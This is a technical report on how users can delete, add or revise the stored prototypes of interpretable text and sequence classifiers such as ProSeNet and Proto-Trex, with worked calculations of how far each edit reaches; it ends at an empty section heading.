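# Editing the Prototypes of Text and Sequence Classifiers: Methods, Evidence and Reach

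## How a prototype classifier decides, and what a user can change

A prototype classifier is a neural network that labels an input by comparing it with a small set of stored examples, called prototypes. In the versions for text and event sequences, each prototype is a readable sequence, such as a restaurant review from the training data, and the label of a new review depends on how close it is to each stored one. The approach descends from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI in which a program settles a new case by looking up similar past cases. Because the prototypes are readable, a user who objects to them can delete, add or rewrite one, then train the model further so that its other parts fit the changed set. The model compares every input with the same prototypes, so an edit can affect inputs beyond the few that the user has usually looked at. How far these effects spread is poorly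 measured.

The word "prototype" has several meanings in machine learning. In few-shot learning, where a model learns a class from a handful of examples, it often means the average of those examples' vectors, which need not resemble any real example. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses the word more strictly, for a vector that is "very close or identical to" an item in the training set. The papers on sequence classifiers adopted this stricter meaning.

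### From a review to a label

ProSeNet, a sequence classifier that Yao Ming and colleagues presented in 2019, shows the mechanism in its simplest form. An encoder, in this case a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time, turns the input into a vector e. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. Each prototype is also a vector in that space, p_i, and the model gives it a similarity score:

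a_i = exp(−‖e − p_i‖²)

Here ‖e − p_i‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors. The score is 1 when they coincide and drops quickly as they move apart: 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.02 at a distance of 2, about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Next, the model multiplies each score by a class weight, w_ki, which sets how strongly prototype i counts towards class k, and adds up the products:

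z_k = Σ_i w_ki · a_i

The class weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can add to a class's total but never subtract from it. A softmax then converts the totals into probabilities by dividing exp(z_k), where z_k is the total for class k, by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

In ProSeNet's restaurant example, the model labels a review negative based on two prototypes. The first has a similarity score of 0.69 and a class weight of 2.1, and the second has a score of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. The total for "negative" is therefore 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1, or about 1.78, and roughly four fifths of it comes from the first prototype. Inverting the similarity formula shows that the review is about 0.61 from the first prototype and 1.10 from the second. If the total for "positive" were exactly zero, the softmax would give "negative" a probability of about 0.86. Any resemblance to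 a positive prototype would lower that probability.

This sum explains the decision and is also the computation that produces it. Li and colleagues designed their network this way because an explanation that a separate program produces afterwards can be convincing but wrong about how the classifier reached its answer. A reader can see that the score was 0.69 and which stored review it belongs to, but not why the encoder placed the two reviews that close together, which matters a good deal for editing. The reviews might share a complaint, a length or a turn of phrase.

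### Keeping the prototypes readable

The prototype vectors are free parameters, which gradient descent adjusts during training to lower the loss. A vector can therefore end up at an arbitrary point in the latent space, with no text attached to it. Li and colleagues, who worked with images, addressed this by training a decoder, a network that turns a vector back into an image. This method works less well for language because a small step in latent space has no corresponding small change in wording.

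ProSeNet uses projection instead. At intervals during training, it finds the training sequence whose vector is nearest to p_i and replaces p_i with that vector. From then on, the prototype is a real sequence, and the text the user sees is exactly what the model compares inputs with.

Projection does least damage when the prototypes already sit close to real data, and part of the training loss is there to bring that about. To the usual penalty for wrong labels ProSeNet adds four more:

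- The clustering penalty is the squared distance from each training input to its nearest prototype, and it pulls every input towards some prototype.
- The evidence penalty is the squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training input, and it keeps prototypes from drifting into empty regions.
- The diversity penalty grows when two prototypes come too close together, so that the model does not store the same example twice.
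- The sparsity penalty grows with the size of the class weights, so that each class rests on a few prototypes and the explanation stays short.

The clustering and evidence terms come from Li and colleagues. Their version searches for the nearest training input only within the current mini-batch, the small random sample used in each training step, because searching the whole training set every time would take too much computation. The evidence penalty therefore pulls prototypes only approximately towards real data, and projection has to move them the rest of the way.

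### The transformer version

Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, put the same kind of layer on top of a pretrained transformer to make Proto-Trex. They train the prototypes and the class weights but use the encoder as is. They tried five encoders, including BERT, GPT-2 and SBERT, a BERT variant that produces one vector per sentence. Each model has 10 prototypes, divided equally among the classes. To measure similarity, they mostly used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (e · p_i) / (‖e‖ ‖p_i‖), which ignores the vectors' lengths and gave slightly higher accuracy than distance in their tests.

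The change of formula has a side effect. ProSeNet's score is practically zero for any prototype that is far away. Cosine similarity has no such cut-off, and a prototype that resembles the input only loosely can still contribute a lot if its class weight is large. One of the published examples shows this happening. The input is "I really like the good food and kind service here", the label is positive, and the four prototypes that contribute most are these:

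| Opening words of the prototype | Similarity | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oliver Rocks!" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| "Incredibly delicious!!!" | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| "I found this place very inviting" | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| "This place is really high quality" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The prototype most similar to the input ranks only third in how much evidence it contributes. Nearly half of the combined evidence comes from a review that praises a hidden gem and good times with friends but mentions neither food nor service. A user who judged the prototypes by resemblance alone would misidentify the one that contributed most.

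Projection made some of these models much less accurate, evidently because no single training sentence could serve as well as a learned vector. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Projection lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) from 93.4% to 87.2% on Yelp reviews, from 73.6% to 63.5% on film reviews, and from 80.7% to 67.8% on toxic comments.

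Proto-Trex also has a word-level form, which compares short groups of words. Projection failed outright in this form because a transformer's vector for a word depends so heavily on the surrounding sentence. Friedrich and colleagues left these prototypes where training had put them and displayed the nearest training text to each as an approximation. A user who edits such a model sees only that text, which may or may not describe the prototype well.

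### Three edits, and the idea behind them

An edit is a deletion, an addition or a revision. *ProtoSteer*, the visual interface to ProSeNet, offers all three, and *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) uses it as a typical example of people refining a model directly. In Proto-Trex they are called remove, add and replace, and a replacement is treated as a removal followed by an addition. Deleting makes sense when two prototypes duplicate each other or when one rests on a bad reason. Adding and revising bring in something the training data did not supply. The user picks or types a sequence, the encoder turns it into a vector, and that vector becomes a prototype. Friedrich and colleagues also let users who dislike a prototype but have no better one to offer ask for it to be retrained from scratch, while the approved prototypes stay unchanged. In every case a refit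 follows, which means any training after the edit, whether of the class weights alone or of the encoder as well.

This approach draws on explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting (2018) set out in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*. In ordinary active learning, a model picks an example and a person labels it. Teso and Kersting also show the person the model's prediction and an explanation of it, so that the person can correct either. They were mainly concerned with models that are right for the wrong reasons. If a model labels a document correctly because of an irrelevant word, there is no wrong label to correct, so the person marks the word as irrelevant instead. To teach the model that the word makes no difference, their method, CAIPI, makes several copies of the document with that word randomised or swapped and trains on them with the original label.

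Friedrich and colleagues present prototype editing as a more direct way to correct a model through its explanations. CAIPI has to turn the user's correction into new training data, and other methods turn it into an extra term in the loss. In a prototype classifier, the prototypes that explain a decision are also used to make it, so the user can edit them directly.

That is a real advantage, but it comes with a loss of precision. In CAIPI, the user identifies the feature that should not matter, and the new training examples vary that feature while holding the rest of the document fixed. A user who deletes a prototype does not specify a feature. They may have removed a review because it mentions a waiter by name, but the model also loses everything else that the review's vector represented, and the refit contains no record of the user's reason. The edit is also not tied to one input, as a CAIPI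 correction is. Its reach, meaning which inputs the model now treats differently and by how much, depends on the geometry of the latent space and on how the refit changes the remaining weights, neither of which the user sees.

### From image prototypes to language models

Li and colleagues presented their network at the AAAI conference in 2018. It classified handwritten digits with 15 prototypes and reached 99.22% accuracy on the test set, against 99.23% for a comparable network without the prototype layer. In 2019, Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with stored parts of other images.

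In the same year, ProSeNet applied the method to sequences, and *ProtoSteer* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) described an interface for users. The interface was meant to let specialists in fields such as health care and log analysis contribute knowledge of their data that they have no obvious way to put into a recurrent network. Proto-Trex came out in 2021 and was revised in 2022. Later work on prototype classifiers for text includes *ProtoSiTex* (2025), which matches fragments smaller than a sentence so that one review can carry several labels.

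In 2026, researchers extended prototypes to models that generate text. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRISM, which predicts each next token using a sparse mixture of prototypes but omits projection. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaced a transformer's attention with a prototype-based module. That module's prototypes are learned parameter vectors rather than stored examples, so they fit the definition of a prototype only loosely.

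The accuracy figures for the 2019 to 2022 classifiers are dated. They still give some indication of how a prototype layer affects accuracy on a given encoder, but not of how such a model would compare with current alternatives. On Yelp, Proto-Trex with GPT-2 scored 95.3%, against 93.8% for the same encoder with an ordinary classification layer. With SBERT, Proto-Trex scored lower than the ordinary layer, 93.6% against 94.9%.

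Most text classification today is done either by fine-tuning a model on labelled examples or by describing the labels to a large model in a prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, compared the two on 46 English test sets from recent papers. They prompted Jev, a model that takes a question with fixed answer options and returns a probability for each, with no training on the task. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the paper's own labels. They then allowed 500 training labels plus a validation set on 13 harder tasks. Fine-tuned encoders of the BERT type closed a median 59% of the gap between prompting alone and the published method. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, closed 97% of it on the open language model Qwen3.8-27B.

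Other comparisons mostly agree, though results depend on the task. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, found that fine-tuned models outperformed prompted ones on Turkish shop reviews when neutral reviews were included. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment but mostly did worse on genre and topic. Small encoders also remain in use because they cost less. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, reported that they had a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay of prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

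Prompting also matters to prototype editing because a prompt, like a prototype, is readable text that a user can change. Šuppa and Kopčan found that prompts most often failed where annotators had followed a convention that the label's name did not express. When they added sentences stating such conventions to the prompts, scores rose by an average of 2.5 points.

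## Finding the prototypes that need editing

A user looking for faults in a trained model can skip prototypes with tiny class weights, because they add almost nothing to any class's total. ProSeNet keeps only those with a class weight above a tenth of the largest weight in the model. The user reads each remaining prototype together with its class weights and its neighbourhood (the inputs closer to it than to any other prototype), and checks how many of those inputs the model gets wrong.

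### Prototypes that do little

The weight cut-off removes little from a small model. Friedrich and colleagues report weights from 1.16 to 8.07 for seven of the ten prototypes in their SBERT model for Yelp reviews. If 8.07 is the largest weight in the model, the cut-off is about 0.81 and removes none of the seven.

A large weight does not guarantee influence, either. ProSeNet's similarity score falls so quickly with distance that a prototype far from all the data can have a large weight and no effect. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) counted how often its model, ProtoryNet, used each prototype. ProtoryNet splits a review into sentences, matches each sentence with its nearest prototype, and passes the sequence of matches to a recurrent network. In a model trained on Amazon reviews with 200 prototypes, 92 were never the nearest to any sentence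 in the validation set, while one was the nearest to more than 40% of sentences. Hong and colleagues then dropped every prototype that matched fewer than 0.5% of sentences and retrained the layers above the prototypes. This left 14 prototypes, and accuracy was still 91.8%.

They suspect that the diversity penalty causes this waste. Once a few prototypes cover the data, the penalty pushes the others away from them and therefore away from every sentence.

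Counting matches works well in ProtoryNet because only the nearest prototype affects how the model reads a sentence. In ProSeNet and Proto-Trex, every prototype adds to the total, and the nearest one may not add the most, as with the "Oliver Rocks!" review. For these models, a better measure is each prototype's average contribution (weight times similarity) over a validation set. The average can still mislead when important inputs are rare. In vehicle fault logs, a prototype that matches one sequence in a thousand may be the only one that represents a dangerous fault.

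### Reading a prototype in ProtoSteer

The main view of ProtoSteer, which Ming and colleagues tried on review sentiment and vehicle fault logs, lists the prototypes in rows. Each row shows the sequence as a line of rectangles, one per word or event, with a small bar under each rectangle showing its importance. Next to the sequence are the class weights and a prediction bar that summarises the prototype's neighbourhood. The bar's total width shows the number of inputs in the neighbourhood, its colours show the labels the model assigned, and a pattern marks incorrect predictions.

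Suppose a prototype has 100 neighbours, and its bar shows 70 positive reviews labelled correctly, 10 negative reviews wrongly labelled positive, and 20 negative reviews labelled correctly. The model labels 90% of the neighbours correctly, but 30 of them are negative, so the prototype is close to reviews of both kinds. A user who looked only at accuracy could miss this, because other prototypes often add enough to the right class for the model to label a review correctly.

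By default, ProtoSteer orders the rows by how close their prototypes are in latent space, so that likely duplicates appear next to each other. The user can instead sort by accuracy to find the prototypes with the most errors. The user can also list the ten prototypes most similar to a chosen one, or show only the prototypes that contain a certain event.

Another view maps the latent space in two dimensions, with contour lines around each neighbourhood. Heavily overlapping contours suggest that two prototypes are redundant. This is weaker evidence than the distances themselves, because the projection can make separate groups appear to overlap.

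### Signs of a duplicate

Prototypes that read alike may still match different inputs. In Friedrich and colleagues' SBERT model, four of the five negative Yelp prototypes complain about rude or uncaring staff, and only one of the five mentions bad food. A reader would probably call at least one of them redundant, but their vectors might be far enough apart to match different kinds of complaint. Conversely, two reviews with hardly a word in common can have nearly the same vector. Two prototypes are much more likely to be redundant when they are close in latent space, favour the same class and have similar inputs in their neighbourhoods.

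*GAProtoNet* (2024), which describes another prototype classifier for text, counts distinct prototypes by treating all those that project onto the same training example as one. As the number of prototypes grew past a certain point, both the share of distinct prototypes and the accuracy fell. The count is easy to compute, but it misses near-duplicates, such as two prototypes that project onto neighbouring reviews with the same complaint.

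### Delete or replace

ProSeNet includes a rule for choosing how to edit a prototype, and crowd workers later applied this rule to its prototypes. If the reviews in a prototype's neighbourhood differ in sentiment, the user deletes the prototype. If they share a sentiment but the displayed text represents them badly, the user replaces the prototype with one of those reviews.

A prototype's class weights apply to every text near it. If praise and complaints are equally close to a prototype, its similarity score cannot separate them, and replacing its example with a better-worded text from the same spot would not help. If the nearby texts belong to the same class, the position is useful and only the example is poor.

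One of the 15 prototypes in ProtoryNet's Yelp model illustrates the rule. It comes from a customer who would rather spend "that kind of money" somewhere with good service, and it gets a sentiment score of 0.028, where 0 is fully negative and 1 fully positive. Yet the model matches it with "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it", from a favourable review. Both sentences are about price, but they express opposite sentiments. Under the rule, the prototype should be deleted if the rest of its neighbourhood is similarly divided.

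The other prototype begins "My aunt insisted that we have lunch at Uno's Pizzeria & Grill" and goes on to call the food delicious. Hong and colleagues show one sentence that the model matches with it, about a pleasant dining room, great service and "super yummy" sandwiches. Both are favourable, but the aunt and the restaurant chain are incidental. If the other neighbours are also favourable, the rule calls for replacing the prototype, and the sentence about the dining room would be a reasonable choice. The user should read more of the neighbours first, though, because the prototype's own sentiment score is only 0.603, which is low for such praise, and the neighbourhood may be less uniform than this one match suggests.

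The price example also shows that a mixed neighbourhood does not always produce a wrong label. ProtoryNet classified the whole review as positive because its recurrent network processes all the matches in order, and the other four were favourable.

The number of neighbours to read depends on how much disagreement the user is willing to miss. If a tenth of a neighbourhood has the opposite sentiment, a random sample of ten neighbours will include none of that tenth about 35% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4% of the time. Reading only the closest neighbours is more likely to miss the disagreement than random sampling if most of it lies towards the edge of the neighbourhood.

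A ProtoSteer user can search the stored data for a replacement. Exact search finds the longest sequence of query items that a candidate contains in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the query. For the query "food cold waiter rude", the sentence "the food was cold and our waiter seemed rude" scores 4/4. "The waiter was rude and the food cold" scores only 2/4 because the two complaints come in the opposite order. Other content in the candidate doesn't affect the score, so a long review that is mostly about parking can still score 4/4.

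Soft search uses the encoder to compare the query with short phrases that are common in the training data, then returns sequences containing the closest phrases. It can find a complaint worded differently from the query. However, the encoder's mistakes also affect the results. For example, if the encoder places praise and complaints about price close together, the search may return both.

ProtoSteer keeps snapshots of the model and a history of edits, and users can undo a change or compare a prototype's neighbourhoods before and after it. They can therefore try a deletion they are unsure about and easily reverse it.

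### Working back from a wrong label

A user can also start with an input that the model got wrong and look for the prototype responsible. Hong and colleagues tested how well people do this in a survey of 111 participants, 42 of whom described themselves as non-technical. Each participant saw three wrong predictions from either ProtoryNet or ProSeNet and had to identify the badly matched prototype. Technical and non-technical participants were both more accurate with ProtoryNet, but the difference was statistically significant only for the technical group. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to ProtoryNet's shorter prototypes, which are single sentences instead of whole reviews.

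The survey is limited as a test of whether people can find faulty prototypes, because the researchers chose the correct answers by discussing which match looked wrong. The participants mostly agreed with them. A stricter test would remove the suspected prototype and check whether the predicted label changed.

One of the ProSeNet questions shows why this matters. A customer complains that their car had more problems after an $800 repair, and the model calls the review positive. The survey displays these three prototypes:

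| Subject of the prototype | Similarity | Class and weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-stocked shop with great service | 0.732 | Positive, 0.784 | 0.57 |
| A tiny Starbucks with friendly staff | 0.718 | Negative, 0.445 | 0.32 |
| Fried chicken that exceeded expectations | 0.715 | Negative, 0.751 | 0.54 |

These three prototypes alone would have produced the correct label, because the two negative ones together contribute 0.86 and the shop, the only positive one, contributes 0.57. Unless the question contains an error, prototypes that the participants never saw changed the label, even though the shop seems responsible. To find which prototypes caused an error, the user therefore needs the contributions of all of them, not just a short list of the closest.

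Another fault of the fried chicken review, visible without any arithmetic, is that it is full of praise but counts towards "negative". The delete-or-replace rule covers part of this case. The user should delete the prototype if its neighbours are mixed, and replace it with a complaint if they are mostly complaints. If the neighbours are also favourable, the review represents them fairly and the class weight is wrong, so swapping in another favourable review would not fix the problem by itself.

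### What the displayed text can hide

These judgements depend on the displayed text representing the model's vector. It does after projection, but the user still has to guess which features of the text the encoder captured. *This Reads Like That* (2023), a paper on prototype models for language, adds that such explanations can mislead when training and test data differ subtly in how they were collected. In its example, which uses images, JPEG compression can affect which pictures the model treats as similar.

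Without projection, as in word-level Proto-Trex, the text shown for a prototype only describes a point near its vector. A user may find the text unrepresentative even though the vector is well placed, or approve a harmless text even though the vector lies among very different inputs. *Proto-lm* (2023), which adds prototypes to language models such as BERT, labels each prototype with text from the nearest training example of the same class. The same-class restriction can hide a mixed prototype, because the display will still show the nearest favourable text for a "positive" prototype that has drifted in among complaints.

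The accuracy lost in projection gives a rough idea of how far the learned vectors were from the nearest real text. For Friedrich and colleagues' SBERT model, projection lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on Yelp (from 94.1% to 93.6%), about three points on film reviews, and about ten on toxic comments (from 83.1% to 73.2%). With the same encoder, the nearest real text was evidently a much better substitute for the learned vector on Yelp than on toxic comments. A more direct check for an unprojected model is to encode the displayed text and measure its similarity to the stored vector. If the two are far apart, the user should judge the prototype by its neighbourhood and give the text little weight.

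### Reading 10 prototypes or 80

Hong and colleagues object that ProSeNet needs hundreds of prototypes to perform reliably, which is too many for a person to check. Their own pruned Yelp model has 15, and the full list takes up half a page.

Reviewing even 80 prototypes takes a long time, mostly because of the neighbours that have to be read with them. The ten Yelp prototypes in Friedrich and colleagues' SBERT model total about 220 words, so 80 of the same length would total nearly 1,800. At 240 words a minute, reading 10 prototypes with ten neighbours each takes about ten minutes, and reading 80 takes about an hour and twenty minutes. The number of pairs to check for duplicates rises faster, from 45 to 3,160, so sorting by similarity helps a lot in a large model.

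Friedrich and colleagues shorten prototypes to two sentences or 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that there is less to read. They do this only if the shortened version has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. Shortening can still remove the point of a review. For example, one complaint now ends at "didn't get our entree for", which omits that the customer waited an hour and a half.

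With a small set, however, each prototype has to cover more of the data. Friedrich and colleagues trained on up to 140,000 Yelp reviews, which, divided evenly, is 14,000 per prototype with 10 prototypes and 1,750 with 80. The broader neighbourhoods are more likely to mix different kinds of review, and ten neighbours are a much smaller share of each one.

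## What deleting, adding or revising a prototype does before any retraining

Deleting, adding or revising a prototype can change a classifier's output before any retraining. If the encoder, the other prototypes and their class weights stay fixed, the change follows from the formula for the class totals. The calculations below are derived for this report from the published formulas and are not results from the papers. Prototypes A, B and C are hypothetical.

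### Deleting a prototype

Deleting prototype i lowers the total for class k on input x by the prototype's contribution, w_ki · a_i(x). Setting the prototype's class weights to zero is enough to delete it, and *Proto-lm* does this in its tests.

With two classes, the result depends on the lead, which is the negative total minus the positive total. The softmax gives P(negative) = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead)), so the label is negative whenever the lead is above zero. Deleting a negative prototype lowers the lead by that prototype's contribution, and a negative label flips to positive if the contribution is larger than the lead.

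Suppose a model has two negative prototypes, A (class weight 2.0) and B (1.0), and one positive prototype, C (1.8). It uses ProSeNet's similarity score, exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the input's vector and the prototype's. The table shows two reviews, x1 and x2, before and after a deletion.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances to A, B and C | 0.2, 1.0, 0.7 | 2.5, 0.3, 1.5 |
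| Contribution of A (negative) | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| Contribution of B (negative) | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Contribution of C (positive) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| P(negative) with all three | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| P(negative) without A | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| P(negative) without B | 0.68 | 0.44 |

For x1, the lead is 1.11 and A contributes 1.64, so deleting A flips the label to positive. For x2, the lead is 0.50 but A contributes 0.16, so the label stays negative. Deleting B instead flips x2 and leaves x1 negative. The model's confidence in a label is a poor guide to whether a particular deletion will change it, since x2 has the smaller lead but keeps its label when A is deleted.

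If a prototype counts towards only one class, as in this example, deleting it without refitting the model can only move labels away from that class. Some reviews that the model wrongly labelled negative will become positive, and some that it rightly labelled negative may too.

In ProSeNet, a prototype can have a weight for every class, so deleting prototype i multiplies the odds of class k against class l by exp(−(w_ki − w_li) · a_i(x)). If the prototype has equal weights for two classes, deleting it does not change the odds between them. The model for vehicle faults computes a separate probability for each fault, because a car can have several at once, so a deletion can lower one probability without raising another.

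The effect of deleting a prototype depends on what else supports the label. In the published prediction for the restaurant review described earlier, deleting the main prototype would cut the negative total from 1.78 to 0.33, and any positive total above 0.33 would then flip the label.

The other review praises a restaurant's food, cleanliness and staff. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming et al., 2019), the ProSeNet paper, lists three positive prototypes for it, which contribute 1.36, 0.84 and 1.41. The reported probability of "positive" is 1.00. Allowing for rounding, that is at least 0.995, which corresponds to a lead of at least 5.3. Deleting the strongest of the three prototypes would still leave a probability of about 0.98 or more. A user who tested the deletion on this review alone would see almost no effect, even if it flipped less clear-cut reviews.

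### How quickly the effect fades with distance

A's contribution, 2.0 · exp(−d²), falls below 0.1 when the squared distance exceeds ln 20, or about 3.0, which is a distance of about 1.7. Beyond that distance, deleting A takes less than 0.1 from the lead and changes a probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. The deletion can therefore flip only reviews whose P(negative) was between 0.5 and 0.525.

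A heavier prototype affects inputs only slightly further away, because the square of its cut-off distance grows with the logarithm of its weight. One of ProSeNet's Yelp prototypes, a complaint about slow service and greasy noodles, has a weight of 4.64, which is 2.3 times A's. Its contribution falls below 0.1 at a distance of 1.96, only 13% further than A's does.

Whether a distance of 1.7 is large depends on how the prototypes are spaced. Ming and colleagues applied the diversity penalty to prototypes closer together than 1.0 or 2.0, depending on the experiment. If a review lies exactly at B's position, deleting A lowers its negative total by 0.74 when A is 1.0 away and by 0.04 when A is 2.0 away. The penalty is soft, so training can still leave some pairs closer than the set distance.

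Other similarity functions decrease differently with distance, or not at all. *Beyond L₂* (2026) gives the function used by ProtoPNet, a 2019 image classifier, as log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. At larger distances this is roughly 1/d², which falls far more slowly than an exponential. A prototype with a weight of 2.0 would contribute more than 0.1 until the squared distance reached about 19.5, compared with 3.0 for ProSeNet's function.

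| Similarity function | Score at distance 1 | At distance 2 | At distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet: exp(−d²) | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
| ProtoPNet: log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), with ε close to zero | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| ProtoryNet: exp(−d/10) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Proto-Trex's distance option: −d | −1 | −2 | −4 |

Some encoders spread their vectors more widely than others, so the table compares the shapes of the functions, not the models' actual reach.

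In ProtoryNet, the model that Hong and colleagues built, only a sentence's nearest prototype counts. Deleting a prototype therefore changes the match only for sentences that were matched to it, and each of them switches to its next-nearest prototype. This makes the direct effect of an edit narrower than the model's function suggests, though a changed match can still alter how the recurrent network processes the rest of the review.

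Friedrich and colleagues tested Proto-Trex with negative distance in place of cosine similarity, and with SBERT on Yelp it was nearly as accurate (93.1% against 93.6%). But a negative score multiplied by a positive class weight lowers the class total, and lowers it most for distant inputs. Deleting a negative-review prototype with a weight of 2.0 would therefore raise the negative total, by 2 for a review at distance 1 and by 8 for one at distance 4. Until a refit corrected this, the deletion would make reviews more likely to be classified as negative.

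### Cosine similarity and edits that touch a whole class

Cosine similarity has no distance cut-off, so how far an edit reaches depends on how much the angles between vectors vary. These angles may not vary much among reviews of the same sentiment. Friedrich and colleagues report that any two clearly negative prototypes in their Yelp model have a similarity above 0.5.

One of those prototypes is a complaint that the staff treat customers as a bother, and its class weight is 6.95. Deleting it would lower the negative total of any review that reads exactly like one of the other clearly negative prototypes, even if that review were about cold food. The total would fall by more than 0.5 × 6.95, or about 3.5, which would divide the odds of "negative" by more than 30. Since the prototypes stand for the main kinds of negative review, the deletion probably affects nearly every clearly negative input.

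Milder complaints lose less evidence, but still a good deal. In one published example, a complaint that staff are available to help but limited in what they know has a similarity of 0.58 to the same prototype. That match contributes 4.01, about 70% of the combined evidence from the three prototypes listed for the example.

If every negative review scores at least 0.5 against a prototype of weight w, the prototype contributes at least 0.5w to each of them, and only the amount above 0.5w distinguishes one from another. Deleting the prototype removes both the shared 0.5w and the varying amount. Losing the shared part makes the model less likely to classify any review as negative, whatever the user objected to.

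*MD-ProTector* (2026) describes a detector for text written by language models, and addresses a similar overlap during training. The method removes the direction that a class's examples share before positioning the class's prototypes, so each prototype reflects what is particular to its own examples.

For each film review in the test set, Friedrich and colleagues also removed the prototype that contributed most and classified the review again. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% with SBERT and from 84.6% to 49.9% with GPT-2, which is no better than guessing between two classes. These figures overstate the damage from an ordinary deletion, which removes the same prototype for every input, including many for which it is not the most influential.

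An experiment with images comes closer to what users do. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to remove faulty prototypes from a bird classifier that uses cosine similarity. The researchers had added coloured squares to some training photographs, and participants removed the prototypes that focused on the squares, an average of about 81 each. Setting those prototypes' class weights to zero lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but the loss was only 0.5 points when the researchers also adjusted the remaining class weights. The remaining prototypes evidently held nearly all the information the model needed, and most of the immediate loss came from class weights that no longer suited the smaller set.

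### Adding and revising

An added prototype affects predictions only once it has a nonzero class weight, and its reach depends on that weight. If the weight starts at zero, the product w · a(x) is zero for every input and no prediction changes, however apt the new example is. Suppose a user adds a negative prototype D at a squared distance of 0.2 from x1. P(negative) stays at 0.75 while D's weight is zero. If the user or a refit then gives D a weight of 1.0, D adds 0.82 to the negative total and the probability rises to 0.87.

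ProtoryNet is an exception because adding a prototype can change its predictions immediately, probably for the worse. The model matches each sentence to its closest prototype, so a new prototype at once replaces the old match for every sentence closest to it. The recurrent network has not yet been trained to use these new matches.

Revising a prototype means deleting it and adding a new version, so the immediate effect depends on the new version's class weight. If that weight starts at zero, the revision acts as a deletion until the refit. If the software keeps the old weight w, the class total changes by w · (a_new(x) − a_old(x)), which can be positive or negative.

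Suppose the user rewrites A, keeps its weight of 2.0, and the new text is at squared distances of 0.9 from x1 and 0.8 from x2. P(negative) falls from 0.75 to 0.57 for x1 and rises from 0.62 to 0.78 for x2. A user who rewrote A because of x1 has also made the model more confident about x2, a review whose prediction the old A barely affected. A revision changes predictions around both the old position and the new one, so checking only the old neighbourhood misses the changes around the new position.

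Moving a prototype's vector slightly has only a small effect on its score for any input. The steepest slope of exp(−d²) is about 0.86, so a move of distance δ changes the score by at most 0.86δ. With a weight of 2.0, a move of 0.1 changes a class total by at most about 0.17.

Cosine similarity has a comparable limit, but Friedrich and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 for shortened prototypes is loose, because two vectors with that similarity can differ by as much as 0.63 in their similarity to some input. The changes are much smaller in the published example, a review praising good food and kind service. Shortening two of the positive prototypes changed one score from 0.90 to 0.92 and the other from 0.79 to 0.76. With the original class weights, neither change would move the positive total by more than 0.04.

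### Why near-duplicates change little

Suppose a user adds a prototype A′ at a distance of 0.1 from A. For every input, the score of A′ differs from A's by less than 0.09. Giving A′ a weight of v therefore has almost the same effect as adding v to A's weight, and the model gains no new way of telling reviews apart. If the user instead moves weight from A to A′, leaving A with 1.5 and A′ with 0.5, no class total changes by more than 0.05.

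Duplicates matter more when a user deletes one of them. If A's weight of 2.0 were split equally between two nearly identical prototypes, deleting one would lower P(negative) for x1 from 0.75 to about 0.57 instead of 0.37, so the label would stay negative. The user would see the text disappear from the list, but half of its influence would remain.

A model can contain many duplicate prototypes without losing accuracy, so accuracy may not reveal them. In *Proto-lm*'s experiments, when training pulled each example towards more prototypes, a much smaller proportion of prototypes had a nearest training text that no other prototype shared, and accuracy rose slightly.

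Prototypes can share a fault without being near-duplicates. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to remove prototypes that showed irrelevant features, such as backgrounds, from the image classifier PIP-Net. Without retraining, the removals raised accuracy on the group of images the model handled worst from 71.9% to 74.4% on bird photographs and from 52.4% to 55.0% on another dataset. Such groups typically contain images where the usual link between background and label does not hold. The gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Enouen and Galhotra note that the remaining prototypes may still partly encode the removed features.

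They also tried removal in a smaller model, which scores images against 10 to 30 named concepts, compared with PIP-Net's 100 to 200 prototypes. After removal, accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs fell from 25.8% to 13.9%. They suspect that the smaller model had relied so heavily on the backgrounds that it had little else to use. A text classifier with 10 prototypes may face the same risk.

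### Distance in latent space and similarity to a reader

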